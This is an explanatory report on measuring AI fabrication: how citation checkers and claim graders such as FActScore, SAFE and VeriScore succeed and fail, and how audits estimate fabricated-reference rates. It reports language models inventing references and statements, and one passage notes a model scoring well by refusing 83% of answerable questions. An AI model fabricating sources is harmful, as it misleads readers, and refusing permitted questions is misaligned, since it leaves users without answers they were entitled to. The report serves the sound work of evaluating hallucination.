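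Next, the checker queries one or more indexes. Kim and colleagues let language models run up to five lookups per reference, and found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one index had no match. Lookups in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv raised the share of hallucinated references that GPT-5.1 caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of real references it flagged from 41% to 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the researchers' own lookup program, the share of real references flagged more than tripled, to 43%. If three indexes each lack 10% of real works, independently, 27% of real works will be missing from at least one. It is much safer to flag a reference only when every index lacks it.

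Some checkers skip the search and ask a language model whether the reference looks real. The model tends to flag papers it has never seen. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of the real papers in the main benchmark (mostly from 2021 to 2023), but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Two models with more recent training data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did about equally well on both groups. Kim and colleagues can't rule out that these models had memorised the newer records.

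If an index returns a record, the checker scores how similar its title is to the cited one. "Early treatment of asthma in young children" and "Early treatment of eczema in young children" differ in four of their 43 characters, so they are about 91% alike. İlter set the threshold for a match at 85%, and one of Zhao and colleagues' rules accepts titles that are at least 90% alike. Under either threshold, an invented article on eczema would match a real one on asthma. İlter noticed such errors in a pilot sample and added a rule that every important word of five or more letters must have a close counterpart in the other title. This rule would reject the match because "eczema" has no close counterpart in the asthma title.

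A threshold can also reject real works. If an author cites *Phantom References: Hallucinated Citations That Survive Peer Review at Top-Tier Conferences* by its first two words, the reference has only 18 of the title's 91 characters, far too few for a match. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues also accept a match if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one and the shorter one has at least ten letters or digits. But "Deep learning" has twelve, so an invented title that begins with those words could match the article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton if the index returned that article among its 20 closest results.

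Finally, the checker turns the result into a verdict. Naser's software classifies every citation that it fails to match as hallucinated and has no "not checked" category. Filters that protect real works can also hide invented ones. Zhao and colleagues noticed that real articles from non-English journals were going unmatched in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, so they excluded references to any venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. Few invented journals will have appeared that often, so the filter also removes most references to them.

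### How 17.0% became 0.14%

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work or web page. İlter interpreted this as a stable "equilibrium of decay" and projected how the errors would build up as later surveys copied from earlier ones. After a reader asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's breakdown of its causes, İlter rechecked the work and withdrew the figure in a second version, published in November.

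It was a good question, because version 1 had itself attributed 78.5% of the 939 supposed phantoms to parsing failures. The other 202 would have made up only 3.7% of the 5,514 citations the software extracted.

Of those 202, version 1 classed 154 as having hallucinated identifiers, but nearly all of these came from faulty extraction. A DOI consists of "10.", a number for the registering organisation, a slash, and a string that the organisation chooses. After the slash, version 1's search pattern matched any run of letters, digits, dots, colons, slashes and a few other characters. The PDF conversion often lost the space after a DOI, so if a web address followed the DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340, the pattern captured both as one string. That string wasn't a registered DOI, so the lookup failed and version 1 recorded a hallucination. İlter found such extra text on 116 of the 154. Another 33 were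 cut short, such as "10.48550/ar", and the last five looked like complete arXiv DOIs.

İlter then tried to trace all 939 phantoms to the authors' own bibliography files. The new software verified 652 of them as real works. Another 208 had no counterpart in any bibliography and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. İlter reviewed 37 of the remaining 79 by hand and found no fabrication. The other 42 were real works with a wrong identifier, grey literature or references the software could not check. Version 1 had called 48 of its phantoms "pure hallucinations", but these included 13 verified works and 22 strings that matched no reference.

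Version 1 also missed all 13 fabrications that the re-audit later found. It extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contain a third of all the references and nine of the fabrications. The other four are in a paper that it did process, but none of the strings it extracted matches them. Its sensitivity and precision were therefore both zero. The stored data still gave each of the 16 papers a phantom rate of 0%, as if the software had checked them and found nothing wrong.

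For the re-audit, İlter took the references from the LaTeX source files used to typeset the papers instead of from the PDFs. All 50 papers yielded a bibliography, for a total of 9,281 references. İlter also used a stricter DOI pattern, which stopped at spaces, commas and curly brackets, and never counted a failed lookup as evidence that a work did not exist. Removing 269 items that were grey literature or that the software could not check left 9,012 references. The software verified 8,645 of these and identified 41 as real works with a faulty identifier. The other 326 went to hand review.

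| Verdict after hand review | References |
|---|---:|
| Real, found as cited or under a later title | 189 |
| Grey literature | 79 |
| Real, but missing from the indexes searched | 19 |
| Real, with an entry damaged in extraction | 18 |
| Fabricated (chimeric) | 9 |
| Probably fabricated (no trace found) | 4 |
| Real, with an altered title or author name | 4 |
| Unresolved | 4 |
| Total | 326 |

Thirteen fabrications in 9,012 references is a rate of 0.14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%. If the four unresolved references were also fabricated, the rate would be 0.19%. The interval is valid only if fabrications occur independently, but 11 of the 13 are in two papers and 46 papers have none. Without those two papers the rate would be about 0.02%, so another sample of 50 surveys could easily give a rate outside the interval.

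Claude helped prepare the verdicts in the hand review and İlter reviewed them, but no second person checked any of them. Only 46 of the 326 references got an individual search. For the other 280, İlter relied on the record the software had found, the entry and general knowledge of the literature. Most of those were fairly easy cases, because the authors matched the record or the item was clearly grey literature. Some searches also failed because DBLP blocked automated queries and arXiv's title search stopped partway through.

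A further weakness, which İlter does not list, is that the software compared only titles for the 8,645 references that passed automatically. It compared authors only for the 326 references that had already failed, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would have counted as verified. In *Testing Our Foundations*, 17 of the 30 hallucinated references attached false details to a real title. If İlter's surveys had the same mix and the software passed all references of this kind, the true rate would be about 0.33%. This is more than twice the reported rate but only a fiftieth of 17.0%.

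### Five checkers on the same references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr ran five openly available checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and judged 33 problematic and 71 sound.

| Checker | Problems caught (of 33) | Sensitivity | Sound references flagged (of 71) | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
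| *RefChecker* | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% | 47% |
| *CheckIfExist* | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% | 48% |
| *Hallucinator* | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% | 51% |
| *HalRef* | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% | 31% |
| *HalluCiteChecker* | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% | 47% |

*HalRef* flagged sound references at a slightly higher rate than problematic ones, so its flags were not evidence of a problem. About half of the other four checkers' flags were correct, but nearly a third of the references they checked were problematic. A typical published paper would have a much lower proportion of problematic references, so a much lower proportion of the flags would be correct.

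"Problematic" here covers wrong DOIs, mismatched venues and mistakes about whether a paper has been published, as well as fabrication, so the sensitivities don't show how well the checkers find invented works. The false-positive rates are easier to interpret, but they come from only three documents, and one badly converted PDF could account for many of the errors. Badalova and Mayr also don't explain how they reduced each checker's output to a yes or no. *RefChecker* reports minor warnings separately from its assessment of whether a reference is hallucinated. If warnings counted as flags, the 51% overstates how often *RefChecker* calls a real work invented.

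Published fabrication rates already depend on this software. Russinovich and colleagues used *RefChecker* to audit four conferences and report that in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security (a computer-security conference) contained at least two references that were likely hallucinated. Checking errors probably don't explain the entire result, because they also found that the rate rose at several conferences after the release of ChatGPT, and a constant error rate would not cause a rise. But a small error rate could produce a figure that high. If every paper had 50 references, all of them real, and the whole procedure, including the final web search, wrongly labeled 0.7% of real references, then 4.8% of papers would have at least two such labels. That error rate is far below the one in Badalova and Mayr's test.

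### A better checker at a low base rate

The checker described in *CiteAudit* is much more accurate. The paper's real-world test set has 2,889 correct references and 467 that its researchers labelled as fake. (Another table lists 79 fakes and doesn't explain the difference.) The checker caught 444 of the fakes (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of the correct references (5.2%), so about three-quarters of its flags were right.

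At İlter's rate of 0.14%, nearly all of the checker's flags would be wrong. Among 100,000 references, 140 would be fabricated, and the checker would catch about 133 of them. It would also flag about 5,150 real references, or 39 for every fabricated one it caught. For at least half of its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than about one real reference in 750.

The ratio of 39 to 1 counts only fabricated references as true finds. *CiteAudit* also counts a real work as fake if details such as an author or the venue are wrong, and such errors are more common than fabrications. Besides the 13 fabrications, İlter found 45 references that gave the wrong identifier, title or author name for a real work. If all 58 count as true finds, the ratio falls to about 8 to 1.

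*CiteAudit*'s second test set uses tidy official records as the real references and altered copies of such records as the fakes. Comparing the two sets shows how much a checker's false-positive rate can depend on the condition of the references.

| Checker | Fakes caught, real-world set | Real references flagged, tidy set | Real references flagged, real-world set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *CiteAudit* | 95% | 4% | 5% |
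| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 0% | 48% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the tidy set, but it flagged nearly half of the real references in the other set, which came from actual manuscripts. *CiteAudit* attributes the difficulty of the manuscript references to noise and missing details, and adds that general-purpose models did not reliably run a search even when told to. The models are from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

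GPTZero's 72% is well below the 99% the company claims. *CiteAudit*'s strict definition of "fake" may explain some of the missed fakes, but not the false alarms, because those references were correct in every field the researchers checked.

*CiteAudit* probably understates the false-positive rates. Its researchers labelled a reference as real only if they could find the work, and they left out any reference they could not agree on. Kim and colleagues took nearly all their real references from DBLP and confirmed that each title was in at least two databases. A real thesis or report that no index lists is unlikely to be among either benchmark's real references, but checkers are especially likely to flag such works by mistake.

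Kim and colleagues got their best results with a rule-based program that settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model that can search. The best combination caught 99% of hallucinated references and flagged 3.7% of real ones. They treat this result as an upper bound, because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. Even so, if 0.14% of references were hallucinated, it would flag about 27 real references for every hallucinated one it caught, so someone would still have to check every flag by hand. The organisers of ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, ran an automated checker on submissions and, according to Kim and colleagues, reported a significant false-positive rate.

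### Chimeric references that pass the check

A checker can avoid most false alarms by accepting any reference with a working identifier, but it will then miss most fabrications. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, a program that only looked up DOIs flagged 4.3% of real references and 22% of hallucinated ones.

Besides the Self-Refine reference, İlter found one chimeric reference with a correct arXiv number. The number belongs to a real paper on "CodeMixBench" by Sheokand and Sawant, but the reference has a different title, two extra co-authors and a conference listed as the venue. A checker that looks up the number finds a real paper on the right subject by two of the people named. The two invented co-authors also appear in a reference to a translation paper for which İlter found no record. An author is unlikely to add the same two names twice by mistake, although İlter warns that the repetition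 does not prove that a language model wrote the references.

Other chimeric references have an identifier that only looks right. REPE is a real method from a paper by six researchers at ACL 2024. One survey cites a REPE paper with a different title, by Zhang, Chen and Zhao, at EMNLP 2024, another conference on computational linguistics. The DOI has the correct form and prefix for that conference. A reader who knows the method and glances at the reference would see nothing wrong.

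İlter added an automated author comparison to catch such cases, but it flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. The comparison works only if the title search first finds the real paper. For five of the nine, the search failed because the title had been altered, and the software classed the other two as harmless variants of a real title by the same authors. The comparison also marked 67 references as suspicious, but only four of them were fabricated. İlter found the chimeric references by reading the entries.

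When Kim and colleagues tested language models on judging references from memory, nearly all the models did worst on references that list another paper's authors and on titles that differ from a real one by a word or two.

A wrong author name does not prove that a reference is fabricated. One survey credits a 2023 *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A." İlter noticed that this resembles the name of the feature's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, and suspects that software copied it from the web page. A strict checker would flag the reference even though the feature exists.

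Indexes can also confuse a distorted reference with a real work. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited one of his publications. Cabanac did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, and Google Scholar had apparently treated the two as the same work. A checker that relied on this match would accept the reference.

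### Invented works that appear in indexes

Google Scholar creates some entries from the reference lists of other papers, so an invented work can get an entry because somebody cited it. Suppose a 2025 paper cites an article that does not exist, and Google Scholar adds an entry for the article. A checker that later examines the same paper finds this entry and accepts the reference, although the reference is the entry's only source.

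Zhao and colleagues measured how common such entries are. They counted a reference if it had no match in Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex and no record as a paper in Google Scholar, but Google Scholar listed it as a citation or its exact title appeared in another paper. The rate of these citation-only entries has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied: arXiv, PubMed Central, bioRxiv and SSRN, a server for social-science papers. Authors have no obvious reason to suddenly cite many more print-only works, so most of the increase probably consists of invented references.

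Zhao and colleagues accepted a citation-only entry as real only if it had at least three citations or its title appeared in at least three records, so that a reference could not be used as evidence for itself. They still found a rise in hallucinated references with a threshold of two.

Three citations are much better evidence than one if three authors each found the work themselves. But authors copy references from one another, and a language model may give the same invented reference to several people. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions, so an index that treats the two versions as separate documents will count one author's mistake as two citations. Nobody knows how often later papers copy chimeric references. İlter suggests tracing them through the literature, which should be possible because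 their combinations of title, authors and identifier are distinctive.

An index entry is therefore good evidence that a work exists only if it comes from something other than reference lists, such as the publisher's page, a library's copy or the text itself. A fabricated reference that matched nothing in 2025 may have an entry by 2027, so repeating the audit then could produce a lower fabrication rate for the same papers. İlter saved every response from the indexes, so others can rerun that audit on the original evidence.

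## What changes when the claim is a statement and not a citation?

A citation describes one document and usually gives its location. The statement "she won a regional prize in 1987" doesn't identify any document. A newspaper report, a museum's newsletter or an obituary could each confirm it, so a grader who finds nothing has no obvious place to look next. If the statement named the prize, the organisers' complete list of winners might show whether she won it. Vaguer statements can be checked against fewer such lists.

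A guessed statement is also much more likely to be right than a guessed citation. A made-up set of title, authors, journal and page numbers will almost never match a real article, but if a language model makes up the claim that a successful potter has won a prize, the claim may well be true. Showing that the model invented a statement is therefore different from showing that the statement is false.

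### Contradicted, unsupported and unverifiable

A statement is contradicted if it conflicts with a reliable source. It is unsupported if the grader searched and found nothing that confirms or refutes it. It is unverifiable if no source available to the grader could confirm or refute it, for example because nobody kept a record or because the statement is an opinion. A failed search doesn't show whether a statement is unsupported or unverifiable, and researchers often use the two words interchangeably.

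The way graders count statements they can neither confirm nor refute can greatly change the measured fabrication rate. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had three people judge 320 claims from AI-written answers, using up to ten Google results for each claim. They found 176 claims supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. For 128 of the inconclusive claims, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and for the other seven, the results conflicted. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) sorted 85,022 claims from answers to two sets of general-knowledge questions into 77,293 supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. In both studies, the fabrication rate differs depending on whether the inconclusive or unverifiable claims are counted as fabricated, counted as not fabricated, or excluded.

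| | Only contradicted or hallucinated claims count | Undecided claims count too | Undecided claims left out of the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Song and colleagues | 2.8% | 45.0% | 4.9% |
| *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* | 6.5% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The choice matters much less for the second set, probably because general-knowledge questions have published answers. Song and colleagues found so few contradicted claims that they merged them with the inconclusive ones under the label "unsupported". The label is accurate, but anyone who reads the 45% as a fabrication rate is making the closed-world assumption.

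Benchmarks differ on this point too. *HalluHard* (2026) divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number of verifiable ones, as in the last column. *DailyReport* (2026) divides the number of verified claims by the total number of extracted claims, so a claim that the software can't confirm lowers a model's score as much as a false one does.

Counting undecided answers as errors is easier to defend if the grader already has the right answer. In one part of *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), software writes short questions from Wikipedia passages, and another program compares the model's answers with those in the passages. An answer it labels "unverifiable" counts as a hallucination, because each question should have a definite answer.

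NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer financial questions, distinguishes unsupported claims from false ones. An auditor program first checks whether the record of the agent's searches and calculations supports a claim, then whether other evidence confirms or refutes it. A claim counts as hallucinated only if the record doesn't support it and the other evidence refutes it. If every unsupported claim had counted, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms, because other evidence confirmed them.

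This rule can miss fabrications because it labels an invented figure "unverified" when nobody can refute it. The benchmark therefore also reports the hallucinated and unverified claims together, as an upper bound.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three automatic graders from 2023 and 2024 set the pattern for later ones. They all split a text into small claims, look for evidence on each, and report the share of claims that the evidence supports.

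In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked the relevant ones against English Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%. In the automated version, software retrieves five passages from the person's own Wikipedia page, and a language model classifies the fact as true or false. The correct output is "not supported" whether the passages contradict the fact or just don't mention it.

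Min and colleagues examined 30 "not supported" verdicts on PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the statement. In another seven, which they call "page-level contradictions", the verdict came from reading a whole page, often because an expected fact was missing. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's films, but Faye's page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention Faye. These omissions are fairly good evidence against the claim, because Wikipedia usually lists an actor's notable films. An omission is much weaker evidence against another claim in the group, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities, because a page could easily leave that out.

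Three of the 30 verdicts were annotation errors. In one, the annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on its page for *Românul* but not on Arbore's. The automated version would probably make the same mistake because it searches only the person's own page.

To find out how much Wikipedia leaves out, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported ChatGPT statements about little-known people. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that they found in Google Books. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. If a tenth of the unsupported statements about the least-known people were true, the 16% would rise to about 24%, so gaps in Wikipedia would explain only a small part of the fall. But with a sample of 30, the share of true statements could be well over a tenth,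 and a web search also misses some records.

SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and drops irrelevant ones. For each remaining fact, the model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reproduced this search with five queries per claim and the top three results from each. If the queries returned nothing for a claim, it counted as "not supported".

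According to BTW Media, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts and was right in 76% of the disagreements. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, SAFE was wrong about at least 7% of the facts (24% of 28%). BTW Media doesn't say who settled the disputed cases or what evidence they used. This matters because SAFE and the annotators had searched different sources. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's developers tested it only on the FActScore biographies, whose annotators had used only Wikipedia. SAFE could therefore be judged right because a fact was on the web but not on Wikipedia. VentureBeat reported a debate over whether "superhuman" was a fair description of SAFE.

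More queries don't always help. SAFE reads only the short extracts on Google's results page, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a fact that SAFE wrongly rejected because the extracts didn't state it clearly. In another case, five queries returned repetitive and misleading extracts, and SAFE accepted the false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. A simpler grader, which sends one query and works through the top five results, got both cases right and agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did overall.

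Song and colleagues' grader, VeriScore, first discards anything that can't be checked, such as advice, opinions and fiction. It then enters each remaining claim into Google as a single query, and a language model reads the titles and extracts of up to ten results. If these don't support every part of the claim, VeriScore labels the claim "unsupported".

The filter removes sentences like "I am 1000% better", which SAFE's method would extract as a fact. But it sorts claims only by the kind of statement, not by whether a record of them is likely to be online. All 320 claims that the annotators judged had passed the filter, and 42% were still inconclusive. Song and colleagues later examined 40 claims that VeriScore had marked unsupported and found no direct contradiction of any. One was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era (which began in 1868). VeriScore marked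 it unsupported because the search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 in place of the original models. A better model may extract more from the search results, but it can't supply a record that the search didn't find.

### A prize reported only in a local newspaper

In this invented example, a potter named Margaret Ellwood won a regional crafts prize in 1987. One weekly newspaper reported it, and the county library keeps that issue on microfilm. When asked for her biography, a language model correctly writes that she won the prize in 1987.

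| Grader | Where it looks | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Five passages from Ellwood's Wikipedia page | Birthplace, training, two exhibitions | Not supported |
| SAFE | Five Google queries, three results each | A gallery's website, other people named Ellwood | Not supported |
| VeriScore | One Google query, up to ten results | Other crafts prizes | Unsupported |
| *AgenticFinBench* | The model's own search record, then outside sources | Nothing either way | Unverified |

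The first three graders count the true statement against the model. Each of the four would have given the same verdict if the model had invented the prize, so the verdicts are not evidence of whether Ellwood won it. In Bayes' rule, the share of such records that the search can find (*d*) is zero, so a failed search multiplies the odds of fabrication by 1, and five more queries would not change that.

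Min and colleagues would not have included Ellwood in their sample if she had no Wikipedia page. A person who thought to check the local newspaper might find the report in an afternoon, but ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 atomic facts each, and few graders could spend an afternoon on every fact.

### Graders of long research reports

"Deep research" agents search the web and write reports that may contain hundreds of claims. Some graders check such a report only against the sources it cites. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a language model compares each claim with its cited source and scores it 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The grader can read the whole source, so it can justify a verdict of "no support", but another document might still support the claim. *DEER* (2025) also checks claims that have no citation of their own by looking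 for one earlier in the report. If the evidence doesn't confirm a claim, *DEER* marks it "not supported".

Graders that search more widely have to decide when to stop. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several of these graders on 621 claims from 15 reports, including 120 claims they had deliberately made false. Experts labelled the claims, then revised the labels over three rounds. All the graders in the table ran on GPT-4.1.

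| Grader | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% |
| GPT-Researcher, larger search budget | 68.3% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% |

SAFE and VeriScore rejected most of the true claims. Huang and colleagues explain that such graders often default to "unsupported" when a search fails, and that the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document, not stated in one sentence. Judging by its results, SAFE marked about two-thirds of the claims as unsupported, although only about 40% were.

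GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues used as a grader, made the opposite mistake. It accepted almost every true claim, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported, because it counted documents as evidence when they only covered the same topic. A larger search budget raised its cost from 18 to 28 cents per claim without improving its accuracy. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own grader, summarises the documents it finds and then uses further questions to examine the details of each. It did much better but cost $1.16 per claim.

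Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, varied the search effort more systematically, though only for single statements and with one small language model. They checked 293 claims, first against small collections that contained the evidence. Methods that searched repeatedly used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy. The single search wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims, although the model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model did not reach a verdict, and in the other 18 it did, but an automatic rule overturned it.

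One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information".

When the same program had to search about 20 million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Repeated searching didn't recover the loss. Longer searches can find more evidence, as they did when FEVER's annotators had no time limit, but a program may keep missing the right document or misread it after finding it.

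High accuracy on short claims also doesn't reliably predict accuracy on harder ones. The claim checker in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) correctly judged 95.2% of claims from FEVER, which uses Wikipedia, but 87.3% of those from SciFact-Open, which uses scientific papers.

Human experts find research reports difficult to check as well. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists checked in their own fields. Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the 56 errors were false claims that the specialists accepted. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI graders, their accuracy was 90.9%.

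### Rechecking the flagged statements by hand

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) rechecked every statement that an automatic grader had marked as refuted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart-disease guidelines from memory. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each claim with passages from the guidelines. Over repeated runs with four search set-ups, the grader returned 606 "refuted" verdicts in the first round of checking.

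| Result of the hand check | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| A real hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| A mistake by the grader | 235 | 39% |
| Differs from the guideline but agrees with another source | 50 | 8% |
| Matches a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the "refuted" verdicts identified a real hallucination, even though "refuted" should be a much safer verdict than "unsupported" and the researchers had checked the guideline text by hand. The last two rows also show a problem that is rare with citations. A recommended treatment can be correct in one edition of a guideline and wrong in the next, so the grader has to know which edition the claim is about.

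The grader also missed many real hallucinations. After a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims blind, Masimov and colleagues estimated that only 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. But the grader accepted so many more claims than it flagged that a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the real hallucinations. In a single run, missed hallucinations therefore outnumbered wrong flags. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A second automatic grader agreed with the first on whether to flag a claim only 74% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.505).

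*AgenticFinBench* includes an automated recheck of this kind. Software compares each refuted claim again with the saved evidence and the full answer. If the evidence doesn't contradict what the answer actually said, the software withdraws the verdict, and a claim it had called hallucinated becomes "unverified".

### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can avoid much of this checking by asking about something they made up, such as a species. If no species by that name exists, any description of it is fabricated, and the grader only has to decide whether the model described it or declined.

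Bang and colleagues made up names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they mixed words from real names, producing species such as "Penapis lusitanica". For businesses, events and products, they had language models invent names, including a Hong Kong bookstore called "Storyhouse". They asked 13 models about both kinds, with questions like "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the invented businesses, events and products as real. Llama-3.1-405B, the most cautious model, did so for 11% and 2%. These models date from 2024, but Jung and Gonen (2026) found in *PhantomBench* that newer ones also describe things that don't exist, especially when the question assumes that they do.

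The designers still have to show that nothing real has the name. Bang and colleagues looked up the mixed species names in ITIS, a database with more than 145,000 records, and considered a web search unnecessary. Biologists have named well over a million species, so a name missing from ITIS could still be real, though a random pair of words will rarely match a real species. For the businesses, events and products, they used a web search, which could miss a small bookstore without a website.

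Jung and Gonen searched a much larger collection, 3.4 billion documents. They combined parts of real names and terms into new ones and kept the 62,411 that had no exact match. But an exact match depends on word order. One of their invented disasters is "Ava Tropical depression", and a real Cyclone Ava hit Madagascar in 2018. The benchmark would count a description of that cyclone as a hallucination, even if it was accurate and probably what the user meant. Another invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model could reasonably work out what the term means even if nobody has used it.

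Made-up names can also turn up in a model's training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched its test models' training data for samples of real and invented names. Across categories, the median number of occurrences ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones. In a category with a median of 2, at least half of the invented names occurred twice or more. An occurrence may be a coincidence of spelling, but it means the model could have been trained on text containing the name. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks invented places against GeoNames, a database of place names, and invented drugs and diseases against biomedical databases. It also uses web searches and English word lists, and says only that these steps "minimize the probability" of a match.

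A few undetected real names matter most for the best models. Suppose one in 100 of the supposedly invented businesses, events and products is real, and both Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o describe those correctly. These correct descriptions would account for almost half of Llama's 2.28% rate, but only about a twentieth of GPT-4o's 19%.

Even with perfect names, these tests measure only whether a model responds that it doesn't recognise something. The wording of the question affects the result. Jung and Gonen's six most fully tested models gave a wrong answer 16% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, but 33% of the time when asked what its name meant.

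A model can also do well by refusing too often. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of the made-up names in Bang and colleagues' tests, but it also refused 83% of the questions that Wikipedia could answer. GPT-4o accepted 42% of the made-up names and refused only 4% of the answerable questions.

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for real but rare ones, because models handle the two similarly. But recognising that a potter doesn't exist is a different task from describing a real potter's life accurately. A model might correctly say that it has never heard of an invented potter, yet credit Margaret Ellwood with a second prize she never won.

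## Can fabrications be counted without settling every case?

An audit of two million papers has to reach a total without settling many individual cases. This can work because wrong verdicts in opposite directions partly cancel out. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended items were in a catalogue. It gave 24 wrong verdicts, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

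Two audits from 2026 used different methods to count fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues, in the *Lancet*, judged references individually but left out those that were hardest to check. Zhao and colleagues estimated the total from a rise in the share of references that could not be matched, without judging any single reference.

### Checking only references with a PubMed number

Topaz and colleagues took 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central. The papers contain 125.6 million references. HealthDay (2026) reports that the team kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number and excluded the other 23%, so references with only a DOI did not qualify.

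A PubMed number leads to a single record. According to CIDRAP, software first fetched that record and scored how closely its text resembled the reference. References that didn't resemble their records then went through filters to remove false alarms. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the team used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles. Finally, the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and a reference counted as fabricated if the work turned up in none of them.

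The team counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In the sample it checked, 91% of such verdicts were right, so about 360 of the 4,046 probably refer to real works. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but that considerable detail about the methods was missing.

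False positives can't explain the rise in fabricated references. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and about 57 by early 2026. Even if every reference flagged in 2023 was flagged wrongly, the same error rate would account for only about 4 of the 57.

The number of missed fabrications is unknown. The validation estimated precision but not recall (sensitivity), according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Recall would have been hard to measure. If the software missed one fabrication in every 10,000 references it accepted, it would have missed about 9,700, more than twice the number it found. Yet someone who checked 1,000 accepted references by hand would have a 90% chance of finding none.

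### Counting the rise above an earlier rate

Zhao and colleagues' search failed to match some references from before ChatGPT existed. They treat those failures as ordinary error, such as real works missing from the indexes or badly extracted titles, and attribute any later increase to language models. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 references went unmatched in 2022 and 370 did in 2025. They would attribute 270 of the 370 to hallucination without identifying which ones.

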